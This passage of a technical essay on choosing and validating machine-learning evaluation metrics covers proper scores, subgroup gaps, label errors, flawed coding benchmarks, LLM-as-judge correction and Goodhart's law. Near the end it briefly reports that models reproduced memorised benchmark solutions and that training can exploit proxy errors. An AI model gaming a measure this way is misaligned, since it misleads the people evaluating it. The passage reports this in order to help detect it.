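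Researchers trained up to 255 versions of tree-based models on each of twenty tabular datasets, ten for classification and ten with numerical outcomes. They then trained assessors on those models' results on test examples. For classification, they used the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores, all of which are proper. If r is the probability given to the correct class out of two, the logarithmic score is ln r and the quadratic score is 1 − 2(1 − r)², so either can be converted to the other without losing information.

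With XGBoost, a standard type of assessor, training on the logarithmic score usually gave better predictions of the quadratic and spherical scores than training on those scores directly. Over the ten datasets, the logarithmic score had 8 more wins than losses when the target was the quadratic score, and 9 more when it was the spherical score. Training on the spherical score to predict the quadratic one had 4 more losses than wins, though the average difference was tiny. For numerical outcomes, training on a loss that levels off for large errors had 8 more wins than losses against training on squared error. Training on signed errors was worse than training on their size alone, even though signed errors contain more information.

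Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that squared error gives too much weight to unpredictable outliers. But they judged assessors by rank correlation, which measures whether an assessor ordered the examples correctly, not whether its predicted scores were accurate. Converting a predicted average of ln r does not generally give the average quadratic score, so an assessor could come out best in this comparison even if its predictions were consistently too high or too low. The study also concerns predicting another model's score, not training a classifier to recognise a disease. It supports testing more than one training loss, provided that the developer still judges the results by the target metric.

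### Procedures for selecting metrics

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) sets out a procedure for choosing validation metrics for medical and biological images. A large group of specialists developed it through repeated rounds of consultation. They describe these metrics as proxies for what doctors and biologists care about, and trace poor choices to three sources: mistaking the type of problem, picking a metric whose mathematical properties do not suit the problem, and applying a suitable metric badly.

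The procedure has three steps. In the first, the user decides whether the task is to classify whole images, find objects, label every pixel or outline each object separately. The user then records a "problem fingerprint", a list of the properties that affect the choice of metric, such as which features of the image matter to the user, how small the objects are, how unequal the classes are and what the algorithm outputs. In the second step, the user follows a decision tree from the fingerprint to a set of metrics, with guides for choosing when several are suitable. The third step covers how to calculate and combine the results. For example, if a classifier is right on all 91 images from one patient and wrong on the single images from nine others, its accuracy is 91% when every image counts equally and 10% when every patient does.

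*Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) bases the choice of metric on whether the classes are balanced and which kind of error matters more. It advises against relying on accuracy when the classes are unbalanced and recommends F1 when both kinds of error are equally important. The F1 recommendation is questionable because, by the calculation above, F1 gives equal weight to a miss and a false alarm only when it equals 1, which means the classifier makes no errors. A developer who considers both errors equally important can use accuracy, even when one class is rare, and compare the result with the accuracy of a program that always predicts the more common class.

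In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues start from the medical treatment decision that depends on the prediction. They recommend reporting the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition.

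The advice conflicts most directly over the Matthews coefficient and F1. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues describe the Matthews coefficient as particularly informative for unequal classes because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, and they find F1 useful there too. Van Calster and colleagues warn against both because neither accounts for the consequences of errors, though their objection to F1 applies only to tasks where true negatives are well defined. When an algorithm looks for lesions in a scan, nobody can count the places where it correctly found nothing, so a metric without true negatives may be the only practical choice. This explains only some of the disagreement, since much of the advice in favour of F1 concerns ordinary yes-or-no classification.

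Software can also combine metrics automatically. *Comparing Classifiers* (Sabouri, Zolanvari and Haghighi, 2026) describes PyCM, a program that calculates more than 150 metrics and ranks classifiers by two composite scores. One score averages seven benchmarks for overall performance, and the other averages six for performance on each class. If no classifier leads on both, PyCM selects no winner unless the user has prioritised the class scores. Users can set their own weights, but the default averages do not account for how serious a miss is, and both scores include the Matthews coefficient. The developers call the ranking a suggestion, not a definitive judgement.

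In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) automated the choice of metrics with ModelAuditor, in which two language-model agents debate which metrics to use, following instructions based on *Metrics Reloaded*. For a classifier of cancer spread in tissue images, ModelAuditor chose balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient as primary metrics, along with the Brier score. Van Calster and colleagues would accept only the Brier score, although Van Calster and several of his co-authors also worked on *Metrics Reloaded*. Following a recognised procedure can therefore lead to a choice that other specialists would reject. When developers know at least roughly how serious each type of error is, the argument for net benefit or expected cost is stronger, because those metrics make the trade-off explicit. When they don't know, as in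 most comparisons of general methods, a proper score and the ROC area require fewer assumptions.

### Subgroups and worst cases

Even a metric that matches the decision is an average over the test cases, so it can hide differences between groups. The clinic's sensitivity of 90% could mean that the classifier finds 90% of patients in each of two groups, or that it finds 78 of 80 in one (97.5%) and 12 of 20 in the other (60%). Pooling cases from several classes has the same weakness. A classifier that gets 98% of 900 common cases right and 40% of 100 rare ones has an accuracy of 92.2%, but the mean of the two rates is 69%. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues warn that pooling all cases can mask weak performance on rare classes.

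Reporting results for each group separately reveals such gaps, but the evaluator must again choose a metric. A classifier with equal sensitivity in two groups can differ in precision if the disease is more common in one of them, and neither metric shows whether the probabilities are calibrated in both. A review described in *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics* found that work on fairness in medical AI has concentrated on metrics that depend on a model's performance and threshold, and has paid less attention to whether using the model leads to better decisions. Separate results can also mislead if the label is wrong, as when health-care cost is used in place of medical need.

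Average performance is also a poor guide to performance under conditions that are rare or absent in the test data. Kuhn and Buettner used ModelAuditor to test a prize-winning melanoma classifier for use with smartphone photographs. Modest changes in brightness lowered its sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. At that sensitivity, the classifier would miss more than half of melanomas, not every third one, as it would according to the audit's plain-language summary. Such a test covers only the changes that someone thought to include, and it measures average performance over the altered images. Robust accuracy is closer to a worst-case measure, but it is valid only if the alterations don't change the correct label.

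Developers could report the result for the worst group alongside the average, but that result is unreliable when groups are small. In the group of 20 patients above, a 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 36% to 81%. If a developer tests 20 groups of 20 patients each, and the true sensitivity is 90% in all of them, the lowest result will be 75% or less more often than not. Selecting the worst group by its measured result therefore exaggerates how poorly the classifier performs on it. Van Calster and colleagues cite an older rule of thumb that assessing a model takes at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class. Applying that rule to each group would require far more data than most test sets contain, particularly for a disease that affects one person in a hundred.

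## Checking that a metric measures the target

A metric can weight every error correctly and still rest on labels that record the wrong thing, such as cost instead of medical need. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s because they could not measure conditions such as depression directly. Developers have the same difficulty with a classifier's target, so they gather indirect evidence. A valid measure should agree with other reasonable measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not track something else instead (discriminant validity). A depression questionnaire that predicts anxiety just as well as depression lacks discriminant validity.

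### Re-examining labels and tests

The most direct check is to have people review a sample of the labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) did this for ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. To save money, they used a trained model's predictions to flag examples with doubtful labels. Five crowd workers then examined each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded label. About half of the flagged examples were errors, which put the average error rate at at least 3.3%. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

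These figures are lower limits, because unflagged examples can be wrong too. Based on the flagged images alone, ImageNet's error rate was 6%. Experts then checked 1,000 unflagged images and found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. In most of these cases, 9.1% of the unflagged images, the recorded label and another label both fitted the picture. The recorded label was wrong and another was right for only 3.2%. A developer who only needs an error rate can avoid this underestimate by checking a random sample. A sample of 300 images would measure an error rate of 20% to within about 4.5 percentage points.

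Programming benchmarks use tests instead of labels to sort programs into right and wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model solves one if its change to the code passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. According to its summary, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults, so the breakdown is slightly broader than the summary suggests.

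The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI picked because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions can cause such failures, so the selection favoured flawed problems. The 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16.4% of the full 500 are flawed, since this audit did not cover the other 362. Few of those can have tests that reject most correct solutions, because o3 passed them consistently. Some may have tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures would miss.

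OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which a program screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both percentages are of the whole public set, although nobody examined the unflagged tasks as closely.

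The best model on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The agents judged that about 30 tasks were broken mainly because their tests accepted incomplete fixes. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the solution in training.

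### Testing for the wrong target

Checking labels one by one would not have exposed the hospital algorithm, because its cost records were accurate. Coston's test addresses this kind of failure. The developer names one or more permissible outcomes, which are acceptable proxies for the target, and an impermissible outcome that the model should not be predicting, such as race. The test then has three steps:

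1. On held-out data, convert the model's score into a calibrated probability of each outcome separately.
2. Calculate the loss on every outcome for each person in the evaluation data.
3. Test whether the loss on the impermissible outcome tends to be higher than the loss on the permissible ones.

The third step starts from the assumption that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible ones, and the model passes only if the data contradict this at the chosen significance level. With one permissible outcome, the test compares the model's losses on the two outcomes for each person. With several, it ranks the outcomes for each person and compares the ranks with those from random shuffles. Some correlation with race is not enough to fail a model, since race may also be correlated with the target. A model that does not pass may be invalid, or the sample may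 be too small to tell, so Coston treats the result as inconclusive. A developer who tests several models has to plan the tests in advance and apply a stricter threshold, or one may pass by chance.

Coston applied this test to a model that predicts from test scores and college grades whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students, but not for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second version, trained to hide race from an adversary, seemed to pass only when Coston skipped the calibration step. She concludes that its scores still contained information about race that calibration could recover.

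That conclusion is doubtful, because calibrated losses also depend on how common each outcome is. In these data, 93% of the students are white, while half have above-median grades. After calibration, a model with no information about the students would give everyone a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of having above-median grades. Its average log loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. By this test, the model would predict race better than grades, and race would probably be the best-predicted outcome for nearly all the white students, much as in Coston's result.

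The area under the ROC curve does not have this problem. For the original model it was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the concern about that model is justified. The evidence against the second version is weaker. Its scores correlated at 0.10 with race, down from 0.39, and at 0.14 to 0.21 with the three measures of success. Dividing each loss by the loss of a model that always predicts the base rate, as the scaled Brier score does, would make the comparison fairer.

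Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. COMPAS failed when the impermissible outcome was being under 25, but the base rate may again have contributed, since fewer than a third of the defendants were that young. It narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Even a pass would have been limited evidence, because the test checks only discriminant validity. A score can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor proxy for crime.

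### Scoring changes in both directions

Coston's test needs a recorded impermissible outcome. Developers can also alter the inputs and see which changes the model responds to. They need to include both changes that should alter the answer and changes that should not. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested both kinds on models that score how well a caption fits a picture. The test used 40,000 photographs with five captions each. A program made paraphrases, for example by putting "a photo of" before the caption, and "flips", which replace one word to change the object, colour or number.

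Let s(I, c) be the model's score for image I and caption c, let c′ be a paraphrase and let c† be a flip. The three measures are

invariance error = average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|
sensitivity gap = average of [s(I, c) − s(I, c†)]
positive rate = share of flips for which s(I, c) > s(I, c†).

| Model | Invariance error (lower is better) | Sensitivity gap (higher is better) | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
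| Same score for every caption (calculated) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| SigLIP base, 224 pixels | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |

A model that gives every caption the same score has a perfect invariance error, but the failure shows in its gap and positive rate. The positive rate is the safest of the three for comparing models, because a narrow range of scores is enough to make both the invariance error and the gap small. Splitting the results by the kind of change is also useful. CLIP preferred the original caption to 95% of the flips that changed an object, but to only 66% of those that changed a number.

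Lee attributes SigLIP's poor result to its training objective, but a fault in how the test presented text to SigLIP could produce the same figures. SigLIP classifies photographs well by choosing among captions that name different objects, so it should not prefer the wrong object half the time. The figures therefore need an independent check. Flipping a caption by rule can also fail to make it false. If a picture shows a dog and a cat, the caption may still be true after "cat" replaces "dog".

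For a classifier, the developer can use labels on both sets of pairs and give credit only when the answer after the change is correct. In its tests, Balanced Adversarial Training counted any change of answer after an antonym swap as a success, even if the new answer was wrong.

### Accurate probes that respond to something else

This kind of check is especially important for probes, because researchers use them to measure what a language model represents internally. Klein (2026) explains in *Decodability Is Not Validity* why a probe that predicts a concept accurately may not measure it, even though accuracy is the usual evidence that it does. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. A probe with the score T + 0.8N gives every review that praises the service at least 1 and every other review at most 0.8. Its ROC area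 is therefore 1, the same as for a probe that measures T alone. Yet changing only the opinion of the food from criticism to praise raises its score by 0.8.

Klein trained many probes on two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using data in which the concept and an irrelevant attribute agreed 90% of the time. He then edited test texts to change only the attribute, and divided the average change in the probe's score by the gap in score between the concept's two classes. A shift of 100% means the irrelevant edit moved the score as far as a change of class would. The table covers only probes whose area under the ROC curve was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

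| Concept | Attribute edited | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Negative product review | Negation | 3–12% | 2–11% |

Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes were less affected. Its rank correlation with the shift ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting. The shift came mainly from the training data. When Klein trained on data in which the concept and the attribute were unrelated, the average shift mostly disappeared. On the restaurant reviews, this was partly because individual shifts cancelled out, since edits to the text about food still raised some service scores and lowered others.

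Where developers cannot rebalance the training data, Klein suggests choosing the probe that does best on examples where the concept and the attribute disagree. For Qwen on the restaurant reviews, this lowered the shift from 69% to 54% and reduced the area under the ROC curve by 0.012. Adding probes that had the attribute's direction removed from the model's activity lowered the shift to 34%. The method protects only against attributes that someone has named. The shift sizes are approximate for the restaurant reviews, where two language models checked the edits and jointly accepted only 41%. The probes' rankings changed little under other filters.

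### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Developers often have too many outputs for people to judge, so they use a program, increasingly a language model, as a grader. If they know how often the grader errs, they can correct the rate it reports. Let θ be the true share of faulty outputs, p the share the grader flags, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flags consist of faults caught and false alarms:

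p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

which rearranges to

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978, uses a grader's sensitivity and specificity to estimate the true rate of faulty outputs from the share it flags. If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 15% of outputs, the true rate is (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10/0.85, or 11.8%. Among 10,000 outputs, about 1,176 are faulty. The grader correctly flags 1,059 of these and wrongly flags 441 of the rest, for a total of 1,500 flags.

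The error rates come from a trusted sample labelled by people, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. If the specificity of 95% came from only 100 sound outputs, values from about 89% to 98% would be plausible, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the sample being evaluated. It also gives a way to divide the labelling effort between faulty and sound outputs.

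The correction works badly when the grader is weak. With 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. The interval can widen sharply in such cases (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If the grader flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the grader flagged nothing even though people had confirmed 23 defects.

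The formula can also give impossible answers when the error rates do not fit the data. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies came out above 100%, and for 28 of them the entire confidence interval was above 100%. A mismatch is more dangerous when the answer looks reasonable, because there is no such visible warning. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and measured its sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) on 164 pairs. None of those pairs compared two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the same rates held for such pairs.

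Wrongly assuming that a grader has the same error rates on two models can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose 12% of model A's outputs and 10% of model B's are faulty. The grader catches 90% of the faulty outputs from either model, but it also wrongly flags 5% of A's sound outputs and 10% of B's. It therefore flags 15.2% of A's outputs and 18% of B's. Correcting both figures with the rates measured on A gives 12% for A and 15.3% for B, so B looks worse although it is better. Labeling some outputs from each model makes it possible to estimate the grader's error rates separately and correct each figure with its own rates.

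Prediction-powered inference is an alternative correction that takes the grader's rate on all outputs and adds the human rate minus the grader's rate, both measured on the labelled outputs. If the grader flags 15% of all outputs and 15.4% of the labelled sample, and people find 12% of that sample faulty, the estimate is 15 + (12 − 15.4) = 11.6%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that this method fails when the choice of which outputs to label depends on the answers.

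### Diagnosing a proxy before correcting it

Labelled cases are rarely a random sample, because reviewers spend their time on suspicious ones. In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe software that Meta uses to check for non-random sampling and other faults before applying a correction. The software works at four levels.

| Level | Question | Correction if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
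| Representativity | Do the labelled cases resemble the whole population? | Give under-represented cases more weight |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the target case by case? | Recalibrate it, or replace it if it ranks cases poorly |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the same overall rate or effect? | Prediction-powered inference |
| Domain | Does the relation hold across periods, places or experiments? | Adjust by the past relation and widen the interval |

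The order matters. Meta, for example, tried to estimate what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts labelled about 42,000 accounts from a review queue and found that 31.9% were scams. But the queue contained mostly flagged accounts, and reweighting it to resemble the platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%. (Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential data but kept their relative sizes.)

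Darmon and colleagues considered and rejected three proxies for the experts' judgement. After reweighting, the proxies caught only 17% to 32% of scams. Prediction-powered inference without reweighting would have put the rate at 10.7% for one of them. The 3.0% is also uncertain, because a small part of the sample carried most of the weight and reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

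A proxy can also be wrong about individual cases and still be useful overall. Another Meta team wanted to measure how experiments affected revenue after subtracting unpaid bills. That figure takes more than 60 days to settle, so the team used a model's early prediction instead. The predictions were poor for individual cases, but across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the eventual effects and had the same sign in 23 comparisons. The team now uses the proxy to decide whether an effect is positive, but not to estimate its size. Because the sign was wrong in four of the 27 comparisons, this policy is reasonable only where a wrong decision does little harm or is easy to undo.

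Correcting an unbiased proxy makes the estimate worse, because the correction adds the sampling error of the labelled cases. Darmon and colleagues prove this for prediction-powered inference. This added error is another reason to run the checks before correcting a proxy.

### Keeping a target measure out of training

These checks show how well a proxy tracks the target when they are run, but Goodhart's law applies once classifiers are trained on the proxy. A high correlation between proxy and target among existing classifiers is weak evidence of a high correlation among classifiers trained on the proxy, because few existing classifiers score well by exploiting the proxy's errors.

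Testing a classifier on new examples does not reveal that it has learned labelling errors if the new labels have the same errors. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on the test images whose labels people had corrected. When the corrected labels replaced the originals, the large network NASNet fell from first to 29th and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger networks learn the systematic mistakes in the labels, or that developers chose designs that scored well on this test set. A ResNet-50 had proposed the corrected labels, which favours similar networks and may explain part of the reversal. The corrections hardly changed the ranking on the full test set.

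A developer needs to keep a second measure, as well as a second set of examples, out of training. This measure should be closer to the target than the proxy is. For example, the provider of a spam filter trained on labels from a "report spam" button could ask the recipients of 400 random messages, including blocked ones, whether they wanted them. It could then score versions of the filter saved at different stages of training against both the button's labels and the recipients' answers. If both scores rise, training on the proxy is still improving the filter. If the score on the labels keeps rising while the score on the answers falls, training has begun to exploit the difference between the proxy and the target, and the provider can go back to an earlier version.

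A few hundred answers will reveal only a fairly large break. Suppose the later version gets 10 messages right that the earlier one got wrong, and gets 22 wrong that the earlier one got right. Its accuracy has fallen by 3 points, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 5% of the time. Comparing the versions on the same messages helps, because the messages on which they agree add no noise.

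The withheld measure loses its value if developers use it often. Picking the best of hundreds of versions by the recipients' answers would favour versions that happened to do well on those 400 messages, so the provider should keep a separate sample for the final result. Publishing the measure can also make it less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions, and that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately.

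The recipients' answers would miss convincing frauds, just as the "report spam" button does. To measure that part of the target, the provider would need fraud investigators to examine a random sample of delivered messages.
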